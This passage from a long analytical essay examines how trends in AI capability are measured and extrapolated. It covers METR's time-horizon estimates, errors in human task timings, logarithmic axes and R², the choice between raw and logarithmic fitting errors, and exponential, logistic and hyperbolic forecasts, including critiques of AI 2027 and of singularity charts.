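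METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading AI models, citing its scores on other tests and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible for assessing risk, but if analysts use the trend to help decide which reading is believable, they can't treat that reading as independent evidence for the trend.

The suite also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable AI models reliably, even when they complete tasks honestly. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. The latest points are therefore the least certain, although they matter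 most for deciding whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

A shortage of tasks had also affected estimates in the middle of the range. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Its failure on every task between two and four hours pulled the fitted curve below its actual success rate on the shorter tasks.

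### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula can be rewritten as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t)

The left side, the logarithm of the odds of success, falls by the same amount every time the task length doubles, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced ln t with a flexible curve that could bend anywhere to fit the data but could never go down. All the AI models shared this curve, so it shows how difficult tasks of each length are for AI models in general.

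The curve is nearly straight over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

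A flat stretch exaggerates progress. Suppose that an AI model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points with each doubling of task length, and that a new version does 5 points better at every length. Its 50 percent point moves by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If the success rate falls by only 2 points per doubling, the same improvement moves the 50 percent point by two and a half doublings, or a factor of 5.7. The GPT-4 horizons lie in the flat stretch, which may also partly explain why they changed so much between task suites.

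To check that the flexible curve wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted their curves to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. They tried two versions, a simple one and one that also allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Both predicted better than METR's formula with a shared β on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the new method doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the latest ones.

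Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential rise, which they describe as an empirical pattern, and their method doesn't use release dates. They estimated a single ability score for each AI model, on a scale with no natural unit. After they stretched and shifted that scale to match the logarithm of METR's horizons, the two sets of numbers agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They suggest that METR's chart may really be tracking general ability at software tasks.

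If so, an analyst could plot the ability scores directly and get roughly a straight line over time. The same progress becomes exponential when the analyst converts the scores into minutes of human work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader version of this argument. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI capability has equal steps like this. Test scores can show that one AI model is better than another, but not how many times better, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the scale. METR's scale does have a practical meaning, because an hour of skilled work has a price. The doubling time is therefore informative about labour on tasks of this kind, even if it doesn't measure the growth of ability itself.

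### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how this uncertainty affects the results. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

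The best defence of METR's trend is that if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the slope of the line stays the same. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the available data can't test, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and growth would be faster than METR reports. Random errors have the opposite effect, according to METR's March note, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated.

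### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software all lay between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Exponential growth is therefore not unique to METR's own task suite. But a computer can check the answers in all these fields, and METR also found that AI models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

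Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use AI models. After Naam's adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, the models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours (41 times longer) and nine hours (33 times longer). Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would imply.

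The difference in growth matters more than the difference in level, since at a constant doubling time a 33-fold gap closes after about five doublings. However, METR gives every AI model nearly the same tasks, while company staff choose which tasks to give them. If staff give better models harder work, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat even as ability improves. The company figures are closer to real use, but they combine changes in the AI models with changes in the work.

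METR itself has begun to test less tidy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

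Earlier that month METR had published a study of Anthropic that used a different quantity, the company's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its calculation included AI models Anthropic had not yet released. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

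## Time axes, logarithms and measures of error

After choosing a measure, an analyst must still set up a time axis, report how closely the curve fits, and decide how to calculate its errors. Readers seldom notice these choices, which often appear only in a chart's scale or a few lines of code.

### Counting down to a chosen date

On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 years to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. This lets an analyst put the first stars and the transistor on one chart. But the axis shows how long before some date each event happened, and someone has to supply the date. For a hyperbola, analysts usually count the years left until the singularity. Taking logarithms of y = C/(t* − t) gives

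log y = log C − log(t* − t)

which is a straight line with a slope of −1 when both axes are logarithmic.

The analyst must choose t* before plotting any point on such a chart. Von Foerster and colleagues acknowledged in 1960 that their population estimates should fall on a straight line "if (and only if)" an appropriate date had been set. Korotayev drew his chart of Modis's milestones with his best-fitting date, 2029, as its endpoint. The points fall very close to a straight line partly because he chose the date that gave the best fit, so the straightness is not further evidence for 2029.

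Korotayev drew the best-fitting exponential on the same axes, where it appears as a curve that misses the points by a wide margin, so a constant percentage growth rate can't describe the list. A wrong date would also be visible, because the most recent points curve above the line if t* is too late and below it if t* is too early.

However, only the most recent points are this sensitive to the singularity date. Moving the date from 2029 to 2060 adds 31 years to every event's distance from it. An event of 10,000 years ago shifts by about 0.3 percent, while an event of 1900 goes from 129 years before the singularity to 160, a shift of 24 percent. Of the 26 points on Korotayev's chart, only the four from the Renaissance onwards shift by more than 5 percent. Because the other 22 cover nearly seven of the chart's eight powers of ten, the line looks long and straight with almost any date in this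 century, and the last four points determine the estimated date.

### Counting back from the present

Kurzweil's double logarithmic charts count back from the present instead, and show the time from each event to the next. The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that one of them stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. He extended its line to the previous month and reported in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If each interval is about half the time between the event and the present, an invention made a month ago should have had a successor two weeks later, and that successor should have had its own within another week. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the line can be extended to ever shorter intervals without reaching the present.

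Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a double logarithmic plot can't be extended, because a logarithmic time axis can't go into the future. He wrote that the plot shows only that change has accelerated in the past. A year later, Kurzweil (2006) repeated this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". For forecasts, he wants a linear axis for time and a logarithmic axis only for the other quantity.

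Kurzweil is right that an axis measuring time before the present can't show future dates. But Drum extended the line only over three decades that had already passed, and the inventions it predicted for those decades had not appeared. Kurzweil's answer also implies that his chart can't be used to date the singularity.

The writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that any such chart puts the singularity at "now", and that Benjamin Franklin, drawing it in 1800, would have concluded that the singularity was due in 1800. That is true if every generation makes a new list crowded towards its own time, but not if the list is fixed. On Modis's list the Renaissance milestone falls in 1461, which is 339 years before 1800. Halving that gives 170 years to the next milestone, but Modis has 314. By the same rule, the milestone before it, in 560, should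 have been followed by another after 620 years, but the gap was 901. With Modis's dates, Franklin would have seen the line sag at the end and could have guessed, from only two points, that 1800 was too early.

Kelly's argument is stronger against charts with an ordinary time axis. An exponential drawn on one seems to rise slowly and then steeply, and Kurzweil calls the point where it steepens the "knee". Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew the same exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. A quantity that doubles every year passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 years before it reaches the top, so the knee always appears shortly before the curve reaches the top, whichever year that is.

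### What R² leaves out

Double logarithmic charts are also forgiving. As Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out, doubling or halving a value barely moves its point. On Korotayev's chart, doubling a milestone rate moves the point by less than 4 percent of the chart's height. The usual measure of fit, R², is forgiving for the same reason. Its formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

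A curve that passes through every point scores 1, and a flat line at the average scores 0. When the values range very widely, the sum of their squared distances from the average is so large that even large errors in the fit barely lower the score.

Korotayev's fit has an R² of 0.9989, although the milestone rates typically differ from the curve by about 20 percent. If every rate differed from the curve by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.985, and if every rate differed by a factor of ten, it would be about 0.86. If the rates had been spread evenly over a single power of ten, the same 20 percent differences would have given an R² of only 0.92. Almost any series that rises steadily over many powers of ten will therefore have an R² that looks like near-perfect agreement.

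*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR found an R² of 0.98 for its trend and treated it as strong evidence for exponential growth. The fit is respectable, but not as tight as the R² suggests. With a doubling time of seven months and the release dates of the 15 AI models the paper lists, an R² of 0.98 allows a typical error of nearly 40 percent, or about three months of progress.

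R² is even less useful for choosing a date. The table shows the results of repeating Korotayev's fit with the singularity date fixed in advance. The last three columns show how far the actual milestone rate is above (+) or below (−) the fitted curve.

| Date assumed | R² | Industrial revolution (1775) | Modern physics (1900) | Nuclear energy and DNA (1950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.9989 | 0% | +27% | −14% |
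| 2060 | 0.9988 | +3% | +43% | +9% |
| 2100 | 0.9984 | +7% | +63% | +35% |

Moving the singularity 71 years later lowers R² by 0.0005. The residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the curve, are more informative. With a singularity in 2100, the three latest rates all lie above the curve, two of them well above it, as expected if the date is too late. With 2060 the pattern is much weaker, and three points are too few to rule out chance.

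Modis complained in 2006 that Kurzweil displays R² on his exponential fits as "a stamp of quality control". To show how little it proves, he drew steeply rising data beside an almost horizontal line and gave their R² as 1.000. He was using R² as a squared correlation, which ignores level and steepness and measures only how closely two series follow a linear relationship. This problem doesn't arise with a line fitted to the data by least squares, because an R² of 1 then means that the line passes through every point. If Kurzweil fitted his curves in the usual way, the drawing proves less against him than Modis thought. The wide range of the data is a better objection to Kurzweil's use of R².

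Modis recommends replacing R² with the sum of squared differences or chi-square, which he had used for his own list. But chi-square requires error estimates, and for milestones analysts have to guess them.

Plotting the residuals against time requires no such guess. For world population in 1650, 1850, 1950, 1960, 2000 and 2020 (0.5, 1.13, 2.5, 3.0, 6.0 and 7.79 billion), the best exponential fit to the logarithms grows at 0.71 percent a year and has an R² of 0.91, which many readers would accept. The residuals, in order, are +27, −31, −25, −16, +26 and +42 percent, so the population figures start above the curve, fall below it and then rise above it again. Random errors would rarely produce this pattern. It shows that growth was speeding up over most of the period, whereas an exponential grows at a constant rate.

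### A hyperbola and an exponential fitted differently

An analyst using least squares must decide whether to measure errors in the values themselves or in their logarithms. In 2025, one choice produced an apparent singularity in METR's data, and switching to the other removed it.

METR had just published a time horizon for GPT-5. A member of the online forum LessWrong who writes as Valentin2026 fitted METR's horizons with an exponential and with a hyperbola,

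H = C/(t_S − t)^q

where H is the horizon, t_S is the singularity date and q sets how the curve rises towards it. The idea came from physics, where some quantities follow a law like this as a material approaches a critical point. The hyperbola had much smaller squared errors than the exponential. It put the singularity in November 2025 with q = 1, in May 2026 with q = 2 and on 15 November 2026 with q = 3. (METR was still measuring finite horizons in June 2026, so the first two dates have failed.)

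Valentin2026 had published the data and code with the result, and another member, gjm, read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It then compared the two fits by their squared errors in the horizons. For q = 2, gjm's rerun gave squared errors of 0.2088 for the hyperbola and 1.2915 for the exponential. But only the hyperbola's constants had been chosen to make those errors small.

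So gjm fitted both curves both ways:

| Curve | Total error when fitted to horizons | Total error when fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 0.2088 | about 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.1067 | 1.2915 |

The exponential has the smaller error in each column. Its error falls by a factor of 12 between the columns, though the data and the formula are the same. In an earlier comment, gjm gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141 instead of 0.2088, which is still larger than the exponential's. The right-hand column is less conclusive than the left because gjm seems to have measured the errors of those fits in the horizons too, and a fit to logarithms should be judged by its errors in logarithms. Still, gjm concluded that the exponential fits better on either measure.

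Valentin2026 checked the code, replied that gjm was completely right and put a correction at the top of the post. gjm, who had voted the post down to keep readers from being misled, then withdrew the vote. The correction removed the evidence for preferring this hyperbola, but it doesn't prove that growth is exponential. gjm warned against extrapolating far, since other curves fit about as well.

### Minutes or multiples

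Suppose a curve misses by 20 percent for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose horizons on METR's old task suite were 5.4 and 138 minutes. The miss is about 1 minute for GPT-4 and 28 minutes for GPT-5, so after squaring, GPT-5's miss counts about 650 times as much. GPT-4's miss would count equally only if the curve put its horizon at 33 minutes, six times the real value. Fitting to raw values will therefore favor a curve that is badly wrong about older AI models if it is slightly closer to the newest ones. In logarithms, the two 20 percent misses count the same.

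Fitting raw values is therefore a little like shortening the fitting window. The exponential that gjm fitted to raw horizons doubles every 137 days, while METR's line through the logarithms of the horizons since 2019, on the same older task suite, implies a doubling every 196 days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, treats a month of human work as 167 hours. If the horizon grows from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it reaches 167 hours in December 2027 at the faster rate and about a year later at the slower one.

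Least squares works best when all the points have errors of about the same size. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which favours fitting logarithms. *How to game the METR plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An error of three hours is within that interval, but it makes no sense for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes. Fitting the raw horizons would also give the most weight to the newest ones, which changed most under the correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

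Von Foerster and colleagues faced the same decision with population. Their curve gives 95 million people in the year 0 and 2.71 billion in 1958. If they had used squared errors measured in people, a 7 percent error in 1958 would have outweighed a 7 percent error in the year 0 by about 800 to 1, and the ancient estimates would have had almost no effect on the fit. They report their typical error as a percentage, which suggests that they measured errors in percent, but they don't say so explicitly.

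Raw values are better when the measurement error is the same size everywhere, or when the absolute error is what matters. A ministry planning next year's grain supply cares how many people its forecast misses, however well the curve fits the Middle Ages. A logarithmic scale also treats the step from two seconds to four as equal to the step from two hours to four, so a few unreliable early horizons can tilt the whole line. Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress either, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold steps in task length are much easier for AI models than others.

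Analysts shouldn't use raw errors to compare a curve fitted to raw values with one fitted to logarithms, but this happened again in February 2026. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the raw horizons of 15 leading AI models and got a mean squared error of 27.37. They compared this with 339.93 for METR's exponential, which METR had fitted to logarithms. They acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the fits minimise different errors. Refitting the exponential to raw horizons could only lower its error, as it did for gjm, though perhaps not as far as 27.37, since the logistic has one more constant to adjust. Ge and colleagues used their curve to argue that the inflection had already passed, on 6 June 2025. With raw errors, that date depends mostly on the few AI models released in 2025, which had the longest horizons.

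## Which curve is fitted, and when an inflection can be seen

An inflection in June 2025 would mean that AI progress, as METR measures it, is already slowing down. METR's exponential, fitted to nearly the same horizons, has no inflection. Forecasts from fitted curves can differ this much because several formulas may fit the past values about equally well and diverge only afterwards.

After correcting the comparison between the hyperbola and the exponential, gjm tried two more curves on METR's horizons up to GPT-5. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. It looked almost the same as the ordinary exponential and had a very similar total error, but it rises much faster in the future. The other was an S-shaped curve, which looked just as good but rises much more slowly. Its error was lower, as expected from a formula with more adjustable constants.

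### How far a logistic curve falls short

Let y be a quantity that grows logistically, r its early growth rate and K its ceiling. (In the 1960 population formula, K stood for something else.) While y is small, it follows an exponential, x = x₀ · e^(rt). The exact logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + K/x)

Turning both sides upside down gives

1/y = 1/x + 1/K

and multiplying by y and rearranging gives

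(x − y)/x = y/K

The left side is the shortfall, the fraction by which the logistic lies below its matching exponential. It equals the fraction of the ceiling the logistic has reached. The last column of the table is in units of the early doubling time.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall | Exponential ÷ logistic | Doubling times until inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.05 | 4.2 |
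| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 4 | 1.6 ago |

Measurement errors of up to 10 percent can hide a slowdown until the curve reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, and errors of up to a factor of two can hide it until the inflection, at half the ceiling. METR's confidence intervals for recent AI models often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a single horizon estimate can't reveal a slowdown before the inflection.

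A long series of measurements can do better than this if their errors are independent, because the errors partly average out. But the analyst doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the same data, which makes the bend harder to see. Suppose someone has perfect readings of a logistic curve, evenly spaced in time from a thousandth of the ceiling to half of it, and fits an exponential to their logarithms. The last reading lies 28 percent below the fitted exponential, compared with 50 percent below the matching one, because the fit follows part of the bend by lengthening the doubling time by about 8 percent. The first reading also lies below the fitted exponential, and the middle ones lie above it. This arch in the residuals is a better sign of a slowdown than the size of the last residual.

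The inflection comes when the matching exponential reaches the ceiling, K. Doubling the ceiling therefore delays the inflection by one doubling time, and raising it tenfold delays the inflection by 3.3 doubling times. That is 160 years for world population at its 1958 growth rate, but less than two years for METR's horizons if they double every seven months. Forecasts of an AI inflection can therefore agree to within a couple of years even if the forecasters assume very different ceilings.

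### Simulated S-curves and a real epidemic

Alain Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 sets of simulated data to find out how precisely a partial record determines the curve. Their article, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), tabulates the likely error in the ceiling, the steepness and the midpoint. For example, if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10 percent, the ceiling is uncertain by 20 percent with 95 percent confidence (Modis, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, 2007).

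An error of 20 percent in the ceiling moves the inflection by only a quarter to a third of a doubling time. So an analyst with data of this quality can date the inflection well, but not until about the time it happens. The tables assume that growth is logistic, which the analyst may not know.

Modis also warns that, in his experience, every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years, though he notes that this was within the expected error. A ceiling that is too low also makes the inflection too early, so when a logistic fit puts the inflection just before the last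 data point, this bias may be the cause.

A bend can also be real without leading to a plateau. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this with a model of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because their jobs are essential or because they break the rules. Each infected person at first infects R₀ others on average, and confinement lowers this number towards

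R₀ · p/(p + q)

The curve bends whether the result is below or above 1. If it is below 1, the number of active cases peaks and declines. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate, until the virus runs out of people to infect.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The fit gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak and a 74 percent chance that it would only slow the epidemic. The epidemic peaked around 18 April. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 26 percent probability often happen. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which may have changed the outcome.

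They then repeated the exercise with simulated data that contained no errors. In the simulation, cases doubled every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days, so growth never stopped. The fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of forecasts, including a 3 percent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control. Part of the spread probably arose because the fitting method allowed for noise that wasn't there. But small changes in p and q have large effects later, and better case counts can't remove that sensitivity.

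An ordinary logistic curve would have hidden this uncertainty. Castro and colleagues point out that such curves always saturate, so they can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. An analyst who fitted one to the Spanish data would have had to report a turning point and could have been uncertain only about its date.

### The inflection of June 2025

METR's original paper considered a logistic curve but dismissed it because the fitted inflection lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found an inflection in the past. Their fit has a lower error, but this can't show which curve is right because METR's exponential minimises a different error. Ge and colleagues present their curve as a plausible alternative and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

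The ceiling is easier to test than the date. On a logistic curve, the horizon at the inflection is half the ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's older task suite, the one Ge and colleagues used. The curve's mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 AI models means that the squared errors add up to about 411, so the curve is within about 20 minutes of every model's horizon. The curve was therefore at most 158 minutes when GPT-5 came out. It had already passed half its ceiling by then, so the ceiling is below 316 minutes, or 5.3 hours.

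METR measured its later horizons on a different task suite, which raised GPT-5's result by 55 percent. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives 8.2 hours. In early 2026, METR's usual method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. The lowest of METR's alternative values for that model, 5.3 hours, would fit under the ceiling, but METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about twice the ceiling. The curve with an inflection in June 2025 is therefore very probably wrong, though a logistic with a higher ceiling and a later inflection could still be right.

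Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to refute. They suggest that progress looked exponential because a new technology took over when an older one was running out. The older one is the base language model, which improved through more data and larger size. The newer one is reasoning, which developers train by having the AI model work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The horizon is then

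h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b and r are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For AI models without reasoning, the bracket is 1. The fitted inflection is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, after which progress levels off unless another breakthrough comes along.

The errors Ge and colleagues report for this model show again that such comparisons prove little. The version with two logistic curves has an error of 203.69, and the version with two exponentials has an error of 2,874.67. But if γ₂ is very small, the version with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, whose error was only 339.93. A more flexible formula can't do worse than a special case of itself when both are fitted to minimise the same error. The version with two exponentials did worse here because they fitted their two-part models to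 the successes and failures on individual tasks, then judged them by their errors in the horizons.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections multiply one another. Growth is exponential before the first inflection. Between the first and the last, the product follows approximately

exp(−(α/2) · (k − t/α)²)

where α is the spacing between the inflections. The percentage growth rate on this curve is k − t/α, which falls steadily to zero. METR's horizons have so far done the opposite, since their doubling time is shorter in the more recent fitting windows. The two-part model can accommodate a burst of speed because reasoning arrives suddenly in it, but the theorem gives no general reason why overlapping technologies should look exponential until shortly before the end.

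The two-part model and METR's trend give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so horizons from before then can't distinguish them. Later horizons could, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the newest AI models well. In November 2026 METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities, but with errors of a factor of two, a curve only five months past its inflection could look much like an exponential.

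### Counting AI systems in waves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add logistic curves together instead of multiplying them. They counted the notable AI systems that researchers had built by each year from 1950 to 2023 and fitted

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave, aᵢ is the number of systems it eventually adds, mᵢ is the year of fastest growth and wᵢ sets how long the wave lasts. The three fitted waves add 15, 63 and 1,665 systems and grow fastest in 1957, 1993 and 2024. Jin and colleagues expect the third wave to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and they conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

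The data end before the supposed peak, when the third wave has reached 42 percent of its ceiling. Comparing the fit for all systems with Jin and colleagues' separate fits for systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them can show how firmly the data determine the rest of the curve. The figures for 2023 and the final totals are calculated from their published constants, without the small starting value a₀.

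| Systems counted | Fastest growth in third wave | Number in 2023 | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 2017.6 | 261 | 346 |
| Industry | 2022.8 | 331 | 620 |
| Collaborations | 2021.7 | 175 | 289 |
| The three curves added together | about 2022.3 | 768 | 1,255 |
| All systems, fitted together | 2024.5 | 771 | 1,743 |

The sum of the separate curves almost exactly matches the curve for all systems in 2023, but it peaks two years earlier and levels off at 1,255 systems instead of 1,743. The analyst's choice to split the data into categories, which has nothing to do with the future of AI, lowers the final number by more than a quarter.

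Analysts also choose whether to fit cumulative totals or yearly figures. Modis recommends cumulative totals for things that fill a niche and then end, such as the sales of one product, but advises against them for the growth of the Internet or world population. When he fitted Microsoft's revenue both ways, he got very different forecasts. A cumulative count of notable AI systems can level off only if people almost stop producing them. On the curve for all systems, the third wave adds about 96 a year at its peak and 10 a year by 2040.

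A single exponential fits 70 years of booms and slumps badly, and Jin and colleagues treat this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But each wave in their fit is much larger than the one before it, and if that continued, the total could go on growing exponentially or faster. Their formula must level off after the third wave because it has no fourth. They expect new breakthroughs in the long run, so their forecast depends on when the next wave begins, which can't be estimated from the fit.

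One of their comparison curves, the log-periodic power law, also assumes a very different future. It rises towards a critical date, with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, and the formula can't continue beyond it. For all AI systems, its score on the Akaike information criterion was 168.88, against 168.55 for the sum of logistic curves. Lower scores are better and come from smaller squared errors and fewer constants, but a difference of 0.33 is far too small to choose between the two. The logistic curves had a much smaller average percentage error (3 percent against 15), and they fitted the academic systems clearly better.

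### Ever-shorter doublings in AI 2027

The same problem appeared in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It came with a model of when AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineers at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon for 80 percent success. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. In the faster-than-exponential case, each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

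The time taken by all the doublings together is

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start. This is a hyperbola like the one von Foerster and colleagues fitted to population, only with an exponent of 6.6 instead of 0.99. A physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in a long critique that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon at all. It would be the same if AI models could so far manage only tasks of a nanosecond. It does depend heavily on the 10 percent, to which the original model attached no uncertainty. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, infinity would be 90 months away, and at 15 percent it would be 30.

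To show how little can be concluded about this from METR's data, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable constants. Both matched the past time horizons about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six more curves, each with a plausible rationale for which data to trust, gave forecasts for superhuman coding that ranged from less than a year away to never.

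In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that one can draw many different lines through the data and said they liked that part of the critique. They also paid titotal $500 for finding errors, one of which had made their median date about nine months too early. After they addressed problems raised by titotal and another critic, the median for the time-horizon version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of superhuman coding by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. They consider such revisions normal in a young field and argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

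They kept the faster-than-exponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight than the original 45 percent, for two reasons. First, an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon can reach infinity in a finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. Second, they expect doublings to become easier. Going from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 2,000 years should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because long tasks have more in common with one another.

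If such an AI system is possible, the first argument shows that growth in the horizon must eventually become faster than exponential. It doesn't show that this has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time rather than 2 or 20 percent less. The second argument applies to the nearer future, but researchers would have to measure how much easier each doubling becomes. Both arguments concern growth relative to effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grew more slowly, the singularity date would move later even if both arguments were right about the curve.

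### One hyperbola or several exponentials

For long-run economic history, the main rival to the hyperbola is a series of exponentials, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted world output over two million years with separate growth modes for hunting, farming and industry, and found that each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Growth stays at a steady percentage rate within each era and speeds up when a faster mode takes over. Output never reaches infinity under this formula, so there is no singularity date. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that a new mode, with a doubling time measured in days, might appear within the next century.

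The two descriptions are closer than they seem. For any date before t₀,

1/(t₀ − t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s(t₀ − t)) ds

and each term on the right grows exponentially at the rate s. A hyperbola is therefore a sum of exponentials with every growth rate from zero upwards. Hanson's curve keeps only a few of them and ends with the fastest one that history has shown so far. This is why both can fit the past, when the faster terms were still too small to notice. Near t₀ the hyperbola consists mostly of terms that grow faster than anything in the record.

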